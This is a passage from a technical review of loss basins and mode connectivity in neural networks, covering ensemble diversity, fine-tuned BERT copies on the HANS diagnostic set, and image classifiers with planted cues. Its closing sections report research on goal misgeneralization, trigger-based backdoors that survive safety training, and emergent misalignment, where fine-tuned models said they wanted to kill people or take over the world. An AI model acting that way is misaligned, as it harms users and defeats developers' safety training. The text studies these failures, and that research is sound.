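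Fort and colleagues concluded that different random starts lead to different "modes," meaning distinct functions, while samples from around one run stay close to a single function. They chose samples by the method that produced them and did not require each pair to pass a straight-line test, so the samples only approximate a basin. Their conclusion is still the standard explanation of why ensembles work. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, credits the success of ensembles to networks from different seeds reaching solutions with high barriers between them.

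Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, tested that explanation by building ensembles whose members all had to lie in one basin. Each ensemble had five ResNet-20 networks. As a strict test of whether the five were connected, they took random weighted averages of all five sets of weights and compared the accuracy of these averages with that of the members. For networks from independent runs, the averages were 54 to 72 percentage points less accurate.

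Neuron matching failed to bring five independent networks of this size into one basin. Even when Lion and colleagues matched all five jointly, the weighted averages were still 15 to 45 points less accurate than the individual networks. If matching had worked, it would have shown that one basin can contain networks that behave as differently as the original five.

Fork experiments were more successful. Five copies of one network split off late enough in training to end up in the same basin. The weighted averages were now about as accurate as the individual copies. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of forked copies was nearly as good as an ensemble of independent runs (94.2% against 94.4%), but on harder datasets it was clearly worse.

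Finally, they trained the forked copies with distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. Each copy started from the same partly trained network as before, but learned partly from the correct labels and partly from the outputs of a different independently trained network. The copies still ended up in one basin, or very nearly so, and their ensemble was almost as accurate as one made from independent runs. Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough variety for an ensemble drawn from it to match one drawn from many basins.

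The accuracy of the individual members suggests a more cautious conclusion. The table shows Lion and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 image classes, and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Accuracy is the percentage of test images classified correctly, and the gain is the ensemble's accuracy minus the average accuracy of its members.

| Five networks | CIFAR-100: member | Ensemble | Gain | Tiny ImageNet: member | Ensemble | Gain |
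|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent runs | 73.4 | 78.2 | 4.7 | 55.4 | 62.9 | 7.5 |
| Forked copies, one basin | 73.5 | 75.9 | 2.4 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 4.0 |
| Forked copies with distillation, one basin | 75.3 | 77.6 | 2.2 | 58.7 | 62.6 | 3.9 |
| Independent runs with distillation | 75.2 | 78.4 | 3.2 | 58.7 | 63.3 | 4.6 |

Distillation improved the forked ensembles by making each member more accurate. The gain from combining the members, which depends on their making different mistakes, stayed about the same. The fairest comparison is between the two kinds of ensemble that used distillation, because their members are equally accurate. In that comparison, combining networks from one basin gave about 70% of the gain from combining independent runs on CIFAR-100, and about 85% on Tiny ImageNet. Without distillation, it gave only about half. So one basin can contain a good deal of useful variety,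 but somewhat less than the near-equal accuracy of the ensembles suggests.

Lion and colleagues also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure directly how much the copies' predictions differed. Copies that forked later were better connected and made more similar predictions. For transformers that classify images, ensembles from one basin also remained less accurate than ensembles from independent runs, even with distillation.

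### Do networks in one basin make the same mistakes?

The accuracy of an ensemble is an indirect measure of how its members differ. Other researchers have compared the networks' answers more directly.

In a 2022 study that is now part of the thesis, Yunis counted, for each fork, the training images that all of its copies classified correctly, and also counted the images that all copies from every fork classified correctly. Among networks that hadn't fit the training data perfectly, the first count was substantially lower than the number a copy got right on average, and the second was lower still. Yunis concluded that whether two networks can be blended is only loosely related to whether they compute similar functions.

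The number of images that all the networks get right shrinks as we add networks. Ten networks that are each 90% accurate and make independent mistakes would all be right on 35% of images. The second count also can't be higher than the first, because any image that every group gets right is also one that each single group gets right. A lower second count is therefore not evidence that networks from different basins differ more. The study does show that copies in one convex region of low loss make different mistakes, at least on training images they haven't fully learned.

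Lanzillotta and Hofmann compared networks' outputs instead of their right and wrong answers. They ran fork experiments on digit classifiers and measured how the outputs changed along the line between each pair of copies. For most pairs, loss stayed low along the whole line, while independently trained networks had much larger barriers between them. The copies' outputs were also closer together than those of independent networks, especially when the fork came late. On test images, however, the outputs varied noticeably along lines where both loss and error stayed steady. They describe the results as preliminary, and the experiments cover only small networks and handwritten digits.

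A network's behavior can change visibly while its loss curve stays nearly flat, partly because these networks were trained with squared error. When a network matches its targets exactly, changing its outputs raises the loss by the square of the change. A typical change of 0.1 in the outputs adds only 0.01 to the loss, and a change of 0.01 adds 0.0001.

Other measurements in the same paper suggest limits to this variety. Lanzillotta and Hofmann looked for directions in which they could slightly change the hidden-layer weights of a digit classifier without affecting its outputs on 10,000 training images. When they added 10,000 new images of digits, between 94% and 99% of these directions still had no effect, depending on the layer. The result was similar when they added photographs of house numbers or pure noise. So most small changes to these layers that didn't affect the network's outputs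 on the training images didn't affect its outputs on very unfamiliar images either.

This is the best evidence here that similar behavior on familiar inputs can carry over to unfamiliar ones, but there are exceptions. In the layer that receives the image, the directions that had no effect on the first 10,000 images did have an effect when the researchers added more. In the second layer, only 4% to 6% of the directions were lost, but that is still several hundred, and one would be enough to change what the network does on some unusual input. Forked copies also differ in more than these directions. The part of the difference between two copies that lay within both networks' harmless directions was only about a third as long as the whole difference in simple networks, and 44% as long in convolutional ones.

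Hepburn and colleagues measured how often two networks agree on the same wrong answer. ResNets trained on halves of CIFAR-10 did so on 19.7% of images when they came from one basin and on 10.5% when they came from different starting weights. For VGG networks, another type of image classifier, the figures were 19.6% and 11.2%. The gap was smaller for networks with one hidden layer, whose rates were 24.5% and 18.5%. Ensembles of ResNets from different starting weights were also about six percentage points more accurate than ensembles from one basin.

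This agrees with Fort and colleagues, but the comparison probably exaggerates the difference because the networks from one basin were blends taken from the line between trained networks. Two blends of the same pair are likely to resemble each other more than two separately trained networks in the same basin would. The simple networks also suggest that distance in weight space can be a misleading measure of similarity, since some pairs had weight vectors at nearly a right angle and still had almost no barrier between them.

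### How far do these findings conflict?

Lion and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion seems to contradict that of Fort and colleagues, but argue that the earlier result doesn't apply to their setting. Fort and colleagues explored outward from a fully trained network, whereas Lion and colleagues copied a partly trained one, which gave the copies more time to move apart. Their distilled copies also learned from the outputs of networks in other basins.

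The measurements in the two studies mostly agree. In both, networks from one basin varied less than networks from independent runs when the researchers used ordinary training or simple sampling. The researchers disagree about what else the basin contains. Lion and colleagues showed that it includes more varied networks than ordinary training finds, but they needed other basins to find those networks.

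The robot's two-feature model shows how a basin can contain networks that behave very differently, even though copies forked from one training run never diverge that much. On the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, so each step of gradient descent changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount, and w₁ − w₂ keeps its starting value throughout training. This difference is also the network's output on the input (1, −1), so all copies forked from one run give the same answer there, whatever order their batches come in. Two runs from different starting weights will generally give different answers, but they still end up in the same basin because this model has only one.

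In this model, copies of one run behave alike because they start from the same point, and the shared basin plays no role. Something similar could be happening in real networks. Nearly all the experiments on them compare networks that share both a basin and a training history with networks that share neither, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Fort and colleagues found that the starting weights and the order of the batches both add variety, and that the starting weights add more. Forked copies have the same starting weights, so they lack the larger of these two sources of variety.

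Networks can behave similarly without sharing a basin. Konda's elliptic-curve networks gave nearly the same answers despite separate starts and large barriers. Sharing a basin also doesn't guarantee similar behavior. The very wide networks of Ito and colleagues started separately too, and the explanation of why averaging them works doesn't require them to make the same mistakes. Among ordinary forked copies, though, sharing a basin and behaving similarly tend to go together.

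The within-basin studies described here all used overall measures of difference, on ordinary training or test images or on generally unfamiliar images, such as house numbers. None used a diagnostic set, where a network's answers would show which of several possible rules it had learned. Two networks could agree on 95% of test images and follow different rules on the rest, or disagree on 10% because of scattered mistakes while following the same rule. Researchers have used diagnostic sets to test text classifiers, and found that basins sometimes separate networks by the rule they learned.

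## Does a loss barrier show that two networks generalize differently?

A loss barrier sometimes accompanies a difference in how two networks generalize. The best evidence comes from text classifiers that started from the same pretrained network. They fell into groups with barriers between them, and the groups tended to make different mistakes on diagnostic sets. However, the grouping matched the mistakes only loosely, and the groups also differed in ordinary test performance.

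### A hundred copies of BERT

In 2020, McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned (further trained) 100 copies of BERT, a pretrained language model, on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, the network has to decide whether the first sentence implies the second. The copies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of a new final layer and the order of the training examples. All of them reached about 84% accuracy.

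HANS, a diagnostic set that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, tests for three shortcuts that work on most ordinary pairs:

- Lexical overlap: answer yes if the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This fails on "The nurse thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the nurse."
- Subsequence: answer yes if the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first. This fails on "The man behind the nurse laughed" and "The nurse laughed."
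- Constituent: answer yes if the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first. This fails on "If the pilot slept, the plane crashed" and "The pilot slept."

The scores below cover only pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a higher score means less reliance on it.

Juneja and colleagues took the five copies with the highest lexical-overlap scores and the five with the lowest. Loss on ordinary MNLI examples stayed low along the straight lines between copies in the same group, but lines between the two groups crossed a barrier. The barrier was surprising because earlier work on image classifiers had found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights were linearly connected.

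The shared starting point also makes these barriers easier to interpret than barriers between independent runs, because the hidden units should still correspond. When Juneja and colleagues tried neuron matching within each of BERT's attention heads (the components that move information between words), the best order they found was the existing one, though they acknowledge that the search could have missed a better one.

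### The convexity gap

Comparing the five best copies with the five worst says little about the other 90. To group all 100, Juneja and colleagues used a stricter measure than the barrier, which they call the convexity gap. It is the largest barrier between any two points on the line, not just between its ends:

CG(θ₀, θ₁) = max over points p and q on the line of B(p, q).

Suppose two trained networks each have a loss of 0.50. Along the line between them, the loss falls to 0.30, rises to 0.45 in the middle, falls to 0.30 again, and returns to 0.50. The loss never exceeds 0.50, so the barrier is zero. But the middle is 0.15 higher than the low points on either side, so the convexity gap is 0.15. The convexity gap can therefore detect two separate dips even when the trained networks are partway up the outer slopes.

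They measured the loss at 11 points on each line, using 512 MNLI examples. They then grouped the copies by spectral clustering, using the convexity gap between each pair as their distance. This put 12 of the copies in one cluster and the rest in another.

The smaller cluster did much worse on the lexical-overlap pairs. It tended to do better on the constituent pairs, which suggests that its members treated sentences roughly as unordered bags of words. The larger cluster seemed to have learned something about grammatical structure, along with a shortcut that depends on it. Neither cluster had learned the task properly. Even in the larger one, the average copy got only 30% of the lexical-overlap pairs right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

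A greater tendency to answer yes in the smaller cluster could explain some of the difference, since copies that did well where a shortcut fails tended to do worse where it works. It would not explain all of it, because a general tendency to answer yes would lower the scores on both lexical overlap and constituent pairs, and these scores moved in opposite directions.

### How closely do the clusters track behavior?

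Juneja and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 copies of BERT that they fine-tuned on QQP, a set of question pairs from the website Quora, to detect whether the two questions in a pair are duplicates. The diagnostic set, PAWS-QQP, contains questions with their words rearranged, like "How do I convert pounds to euros?" and "How do I convert euros to pounds?" The table gives each cluster's average score in percent, with the standard deviation in brackets. The QQP scores are F1 scores, which account for both missed duplicates and false alarms.

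| Test | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI, ordinary examples | 84.4 (0.2) | 83.9 (0.2) |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 30.1 (11.0) | 9.6 (3.3) |
| QQP, ordinary examples | 87.9 (0.1) | 87.2 (0.2) |
| PAWS-QQP | 43.6 (0.5) | 42.4 (0.4) |

The two clusters differ by about 20 percentage points on HANS, but by only half a point in ordinary accuracy. Every copy in the smaller cluster scored about 16% or less on HANS, at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average.

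But lexical-overlap scores varied a great deal inside the larger cluster. The averages and spreads in the table imply that cluster membership accounts for only about 29% of the variance in these scores. A copy's exact position relative to the two clusters is more informative. Its correlation with the lexical-overlap score was −0.65 (42% of the variance) when the researchers measured the lines with only 256 examples, and somewhat stronger with the full 512. With the ordinary barrier instead of the convexity gap, the correlation was −0.49 (24%). The sharpness of the loss around each copy, another popular candidate for predicting generalization, was less informative than cluster membership.

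A more serious complication is that the clusters also differ in ordinary performance. The same calculation for MNLI accuracy gives about 40%, although rounding in the published figures makes this very approximate. On QQP, the clusters are 7 standard deviations apart on ordinary questions but only 2.4 apart on the diagnostic set, using the spread within the larger cluster. A skeptic could say that the barriers separate slightly better networks from slightly worse ones, and that the worse ones also do badly on unfamiliar inputs.

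Juneja and colleagues discuss this objection, and their best reply on MNLI is the constituent result, since a network that was simply worse should not do better on one of the diagnostic sets. They are less confident about QQP, where they suggest that PAWS-QQP may not capture the real difference between the clusters. They also warn that measuring ordinary performance and the convexity gaps on the same validation set, as they did, could make the two look more closely related than they are. The convexity gap on the training data also predicted lexical-overlap scores, so the result on HANS doesn't depend on that validation set.

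For a third task, the researchers fine-tuned 48 copies of BERT to judge whether English sentences are acceptable. All but one fell into the same basin. The exception was the best of the 48 on sentences from unfamiliar sources and about average on ordinary test sentences. That fits the pattern, but a single network adds little evidence.

### Variation inside a cluster

In the larger MNLI cluster, copies near the boundary behave somewhat more like the copies on the other side, so the difference between the clusters may be one of degree. *The Heuristic Core* (2024), which removed individual attention heads from a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI, suggests why. Removing just one head lowered performance by more than 40% on HANS pairs with subject and object swapped, and removing three lowered it by more than the sum of their separate effects. The paper concludes that these heads build on a shared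 "heuristic core" that picks up simple features such as word overlap. If so, a network that handles HANS well still contains the parts that produce the shortcut, along with others that correct it.

Behavior also changes along lines that cross no barrier. When Juneja and colleagues blended the weights of pairs of copies that relied on lexical overlap, the loss on HANS fell well below its value at the ends, although accuracy didn't consistently improve. So, measured by loss, the basin contains networks that generalize better than the fine-tuned copies. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports a similar result on a bent path between language models trained with different optimizers. Loss on text like the training data stayed close to the weighted average of the losses at the ends, while loss on other kinds of text fell below that average.

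Networks that generalize differently can also be connected by a path with no loss barrier on familiar examples. Juneja and colleagues found a curved path between a copy that relied on lexical overlap and one that didn't. Along this path, loss on the familiar MNLI examples was nearly constant, but loss on the unfamiliar HANS examples rose to a peak.

Results from RoBERTa weaken the link between barriers and behavior. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but had more pretraining, and its fine-tuned copies did better on lexical overlap. The barriers between these copies were about as large as those between the BERT copies, but the RoBERTa copies formed no clear clusters. So barriers of this size can exist even when networks don't fall into separate groups by strategy.

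In the other experiment, the researchers first trained only BERT's new final layer, then the whole network. This removed most of the barriers but only slightly shifted the distribution of lexical-overlap scores, so much of the variation in behavior seems not to have depended on barriers.

The distance between networks in weight space might also explain why they generalize differently. Grouping networks by this distance gave strong clusters, and the distance also predicted scores on the diagnostic sets. Juneja and colleagues suggest that being in different basins may force networks farther apart, and that the distance may then matter most for how they generalize. But the convexity gap doesn't simply measure distance, since a given increase in the gap went with a larger increase in distance within a cluster than between clusters.

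### Do networks get stuck in a poor strategy?

Juneja and colleagues tested whether copies in the smaller cluster had just trained too little, in which case more training should have moved them to the larger one. They clustered the QQP copies at three stages of fine-tuning. Some copies near the boundary drifted from the smaller cluster toward the larger one, while those near the center of either cluster moved closer to that center. The researchers conclude that the basins trap training runs, and that it may be possible to predict a network's final strategy early.

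This evidence comes from runs of three passes through the training data, with a learning rate that fell steadily after a short warm-up. A run that stopped moving may therefore have stopped because its steps were shrinking, not because it was trapped. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), which used the same standard recipe for fine-tuning BERT on MNLI, notes that training for more than ten passes at the same learning rate significantly improves performance on HANS. This suggests that a poor HANS score after three passes need not be permanent, but it doesn't show that any copy crossed a barrier, because the study addressed a different question and used a different task from the QQP experiment.

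### Image classifiers with planted cues

In the BERT experiments, the researchers had to infer from each network's mistakes what it relied on. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, controlled this more directly by adding an easy cue to images. In their version of CIFAR-10, the position of a small box indicates the correct class, so a network can learn to use either the object or the box's position. In another dataset, each photograph is joined to a picture of a clothing item that indicates the class.

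Their definition of mechanism starts from the separate factors that produce an image, such as the object's shape or the position of the box. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention on factor i if setting that factor at random doesn't raise its loss:

L(θ; D) = average over settings α of L(θ; D with factor i set to α).

Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same interventions. By this definition, the warehouse robot that heads for the charging station and the one that heads for the red door are dissimilar, because moving the door affects only one of them.

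The definition is about behavior, despite the word "mechanistic." Two networks with entirely different internal workings count as similar if their losses respond to the same interventions. The definition also ignores how much a network relies on each factor. If one network relies mostly on the box and slightly on the object, and another does the reverse, the two count as similar because neither is invariant to either factor.

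Lubana and colleagues trained some image classifiers on data with the box and others on data without it, then looked for low-loss paths between the two kinds of network. On a given dataset, they could find a curved path with low loss, but the straight line had a barrier even after they matched the neurons. Networks along the curved path differed in how they responded when the researchers moved the box or replaced the object.

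The failure of the straight line would be stronger evidence if two networks that both relied on the object passed the same test. But matching often fails for separately trained image classifiers of ordinary width, whatever they rely on. Lubana and colleagues report this kind of comparison for a small artificial problem in which either of two features determines the answer, and there the barrier did track what the networks had learned. Networks that relied on the same feature could be linearly connected, in one case only after matching, while networks that relied on different features could not.

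### Is there always a curved path?

Lubana and colleagues also offered a proof that a low-loss path always exists between networks with different mechanisms if they have enough spare units. The proof draws on a 2021 theorem by Şimşek and colleagues, which requires only one extra unit per layer.

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter objected that this theorem assumes that the smallest network able to fit the data has only one solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. Reordered copies compute the same function, so connecting them doesn't show that networks with different mechanisms can be connected.

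The proof also cites a 2019 theorem by Quynh Nguyen, which the commenter later accepted does support the claim. But this theorem requires far more units. According to Zhao and colleagues, the first hidden layer must have more than twice as many units as there are training examples, though Nguyen later reduced this to one more unit than there are examples. For the 50,000 examples in the artificial problem just described, the first version requires more than 100,000 units and the second requires 50,001. Lubana and colleagues used 512 hidden units. Such paths may well exist for networks of practical size, but the evidence for them there comes from experiments that found them.

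### Fine-tuning with and without a barrier

Fine-tuning is a cleaner test than separate training because both networks share a starting point. Lubana and colleagues took networks trained on images with the box and fine-tuned them on images without it. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box when an image had one. At a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared between the two, and the fine-tuned network stopped relying on the box.

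One would expect this pattern if barriers reflect mechanisms, but the learning rate could have caused both changes. Larger steps move a network farther from its starting weights and give it more opportunity to relearn the task. *Disentangling Linear Mode-Connectivity* (2023) found that the optimization setup, architecture and dataset all affect whether two networks from the same starting point are connected.

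One of Lubana and colleagues' results avoids this problem. When the box had indicated the class in every training image, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. The network had learned nothing useful about the objects, so it had to change its mechanism to classify images without a box.

They then turned the idea into a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning, which creates a barrier on purpose. It assumes access to a small set of clean images without the cue and adds up three penalties:

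- the ordinary loss on the clean images;
- a barrier penalty, which picks a random point on the line between the current and original weights and pushes the loss there, on images with the cue, toward 1;
- an invariance penalty, which pulls together the network's average internal responses to images of the same class with and without the cue.

The table shows the percentage of test images classified correctly after training on CIFAR-10 images, 60% of which had an informative box, and then fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images.

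| Method | No box | Box in the correct position | Box in a random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 |
| Same, without the barrier penalty | 75.8 | 93.0 | 69.3 |
| Same, without the invariance penalty | 73.4 | 69.4 | 68.8 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network classified three quarters of the images correctly when there was no box, but only 23.6% when the box was misplaced. With the new method, accuracy with a misplaced box was 73.4%, almost the same as without a box. When the researchers kept the box in place but swapped the object for one of another class, the network with ordinary fine-tuning gave the answer that the box indicated 83.4% of the time. With the new method, it did so 8.75% of the time, which is close to chance.

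The third row complicates the explanation because accuracy with a misplaced box was still 69.3% without the barrier penalty, so more than 90% of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning remained. The network still used the box, as its 93% accuracy with a correct box shows. The barrier penalty mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy with a misplaced cue was 36.4% with the full method, 17.5% without the barrier penalty and 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning.

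A barrier also doesn't determine what the network learns instead. On the dataset of clothing pictures, the method without its invariance penalty produced a network that was 74.2% accurate with no cue and only 40.4% with a correct one. It had learned to go against the cue, which is a different mechanism from the original but not the one the researchers wanted.

### Which way does the inference run?

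Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two trained networks still have a loss barrier on the straight line between them after accounting for symmetries, their mechanisms must differ. But networks with a low barrier between them can still have different mechanisms. The two solutions of the robot's two-feature model, for example, rely on different features and have no barrier between them. Lubana and colleagues make the same point about linear models in general and say that their claims don't rule out straight low-loss lines between dissimilar networks.

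The theoretical support offered for the conjecture is a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, but it proves the converse. If two such networks rely on features of different complexity, the straight line between them crosses a loss barrier, however their hidden units are reordered.

In the network they study, the output is the average of the hidden ReLU units' outputs. As we move along a straight line in weight space, each unit's response to a given example changes at a constant rate, except for an upward bend if the unit switches on or off. Upward bends in different units can't cancel out. Zero loss requires the average to stay constant, so no unit can switch on or off for any training example. A straight line of zero loss can therefore connect two networks only if the same units are active on the same training examples in both.

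Lubana and colleagues then argue that a more complex feature needs units that switch on for a smaller share of the examples, so no reordering can make the two networks' units match. Proving the conjecture itself would require showing that networks with the same invariances can always be matched by reordering, which the theorem doesn't show.

The version of the conjecture that allows only for reordering is false as a statement about all possible networks. The two handmade networks that classify points in a square give the same outputs everywhere, so they have the same invariances, yet no reordering removes the barrier between them. Zhao and colleagues' rescaled networks are also counterexamples for reorderings of the last hidden layer. The conjecture could still hold for networks that gradient descent finds, which are Lubana and colleagues' main concern. They argue that gradient descent rarely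 reaches extreme rescalings.

The conjecture would be hard to apply even if it were true, because one can seldom be sure of having accounted for every symmetry. In the small language models that Theus and colleagues studied, most of the barrier that remained after reordering units disappeared once they allowed rotations. Someone who had tried only reordering might have taken the remaining barrier as evidence of different mechanisms. Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network are probably the best place to apply the conjecture, since their units have had little chance to change places.

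The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) overstates this evidence. It says research has demonstrated that two networks use different mechanisms if no straight low-loss path connects them, but this is a conjecture.

### Different generalization without a barrier test

More recent experiments confirm, without relying on barriers, that networks with nearly the same ordinary performance can generalize very differently. In *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024), networks learned a language task that they could solve with either a rule about grammatical structure or a simpler rule about word order. Ordinary accuracy was stable and similar across seeds. On unfamiliar sentences, some runs settled on one of the rules, while others kept switching between them. Whether a switching run appears to behave like another network could therefore depend on when the researchers saved the weights.

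Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training data covered 5,175 cities and included facts such as the distance between two cities, but no city's coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples whose cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. They tested each network on examples that mixed the two regions.

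The final pretraining losses were all within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 7% to 50%. Lower pretraining loss was only weakly correlated with better generalization (−0.41). Only two of the 27 networks with the lowest loss were in the top two tiers for generalization, about as many as one would expect from a random selection.

To find the cause of the difference, Yang and Park trained two of the poor networks to imitate a good one. Copying its outputs on the pretraining text did not change how they later generalized. Copying its internal representation of the cities raised their accuracy on mixed examples to 28% and 27%. The important difference was therefore in how the networks represented the cities internally, and it hardly showed in their outputs before fine-tuning.

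The straight-line test would probably not have picked out the good networks here. They all started from different random weights, so there would probably be large barriers between nearly all of them, including between pairs that generalize equally well. Neuron matching might reveal a more useful pattern, but it would have to remove every barrier caused by symmetries. The BERT copies mostly avoided this problem because they started from the same pretrained weights, but even then the clusters accounted for less than a third of the variation in lexical-overlap scores.

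## Can a language model's alignment-relevant behavior change without leaving its basin?

A language model's alignment-relevant behavior can probably change a great deal without the model leaving its basin, but there is little direct evidence. Researchers have blended the weights of safer and less safe versions of a model and found that refusals changed along the line between them while other abilities held steady. However, they scored the blends on tasks and didn't measure the loss barrier between the versions. Most studies of how fine-tuning damages safety don't blend weights.

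### Equal training performance, different goals

Alignment-relevant behavior often appears only on unusual inputs. For example, the warehouse robot's goal is unclear until the charger and the red door are far apart. In goal misgeneralization, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong outcome.

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must get past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still got past the obstacles, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. An agent that pursued the coin would have earned the same reward in training, so the researchers couldn't have told the two apart by their training performance. They didn't test whether two such agents would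 share a basin.

The input that reveals a change in a language model's behavior might be a request for help with a crime, or a task in which deceiving the user would help the model succeed. If such inputs are rare enough, even large changes in how the model responds to them barely affect its average loss. Developers can also train a model to behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger, and this behavior can survive later safety training.

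### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including statements that it wanted to kill people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

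In one of the original control experiments, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as testing a security scanner. Models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned. So two models can learn to write the same insecure code and still behave very differently elsewhere.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away earlier safety training and brings back harmful behavior the model already had. Giordani compared three versions of one Qwen coding model: the original pretrained network, the instruction-tuned version, and the instruction-tuned version after training on insecure code. The pretrained and insecure-code versions gave similarly high probabilities to a harmful answer, while the instruction-tuned version gave it a much lower one. Giordani also reports that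 the insecure and educational examples pushed the weights in different and often opposite directions. It is informative that the directions differ, but they may look opposite only because Giordani first subtracted the average gradient. If that average covered both sets of examples, subtracting it would make any two groups that differ look opposed.

The inputs that reveal the problem can be fairly similar to the fine-tuning data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested fine-tuned models on 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured each prompt's distance from the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness over 12 combinations of model and dataset. This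 correlation uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so the correlation for single prompts is probably weaker. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which could explain part of the pattern. But the format of the training data clearly mattered. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average.

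These effects can still reach well beyond the training topic. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to prompts on other topics 27% to 35% of the time.

### Stopping after eight steps

Schreiber and Goldstein asked whether a model could learn the narrow task without the wider misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code for about 40 steps, saving copies during training, and did the same with secure code for comparison. To test alignment, they had each copy complete 240 neutral sentence openings, and another AI model scored the completions from 0 to 10. One opening was about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. After training on secure code, one large model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code it described a threat with a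 gun.

In the clearest result, from the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek-V3.1, almost all the change in alignment came after the model had learned to write insecure code. By step 8, it had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill in one run and 100% in the other, but its alignment score was not significantly below that of the secure-code version. By the end of training, the score was 3.1 points lower in one run and 4.4 points lower in the other.

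Emergent misalignment appeared in both runs for only two of the 12 models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Including models where it appeared in only one run, seven runs were affected. In five of them, stopping training early kept at least 90% of the coding skill while avoiding a significant drop in alignment. In the other two, it kept 75% and 87%.

A checkpoint that passes this test may still have changed in ways the test misses, since finding no significant difference doesn't show that there is none. Under adversarial prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B, the other consistently affected model, behaved much like the fully trained copy, while the early-stopped copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 did no worse than the version trained on secure code.

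Early stopping also failed when the training task was closer to the behavior being tested. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, at about 39% progress on average. No stopping point avoided misalignment while keeping 90% of the task skill.

### Do the two checkpoints share a basin?

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the checkpoints' behavior but not the losses on the line between them, so we can't tell from their study whether step 8 and step 40 share a basin. There is some reason to expect that they do, because Yao and colleagues note that models that branch from one early checkpoint are often linearly connected, and the step 40 model is the step 8 model after 32 more steps.

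But models with a shared ancestor don't always share a basin. Barriers separated some of the fine-tuned BERT copies from each other, and also separated image classifiers with planted cues from their own versions fine-tuned at a large learning rate.

A short distance in weight space also doesn't guarantee that all the networks between two models work. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, searched for the most damaging direction in which to move a model's weights. Even a small step in that direction destroyed every ability they tested, though most directions are much less dangerous.

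It is also unclear which line to test. Schreiber and Goldstein used LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights W fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A. One could blend either the complete weights, W + BA, or the small matrices themselves. Suppose B and A are single numbers, both 1 in one model and both 3 in the other. The amount added to W is then 1 in the first model and 9 in the second. Blending the complete weights equally adds 5 to W. Blending the small matrices equally makes B and A both 2, which adds 4. The two paths therefore differ, and one could have a barrier when the other doesn't.

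Anyone with the checkpoints could easily run the experiment. They could blend the complete weights of steps 8 and 40 in about ten proportions, measure each blend's loss on held-out code and ordinary text, and use the 240 sentence openings to measure its alignment score. A low loss barrier with a steady fall in the alignment score would be direct evidence that alignment can change inside one basin.

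Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can easily move a model between aligned and misaligned behavior. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misaligned models at first seemed to recover after only a few aligned examples, largely because the aligned and misaligned training answers differed in length. When the lengths were matched, fine-tuning could still misalign and realign models repeatedly. This doesn't show that the aligned and misaligned models shared a basin, since training can follow a curved path around a loss barrier.

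### Safety along the line

A few studies have interpolated between the weights of a model and a version with different safety behavior, or extrapolated beyond them. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) did this in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, mainly with a small transformer and an artificial language. Each input was an instruction to apply an operation to a string of symbols, and certain combinations of operation and string counted as unsafe. They first trained the model to follow all instructions, then to refuse the unsafe ones.

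They added a varying fraction a of the change from safety training to the earlier weights:

W(a) = W(before) + a[W(after) − W(before)].

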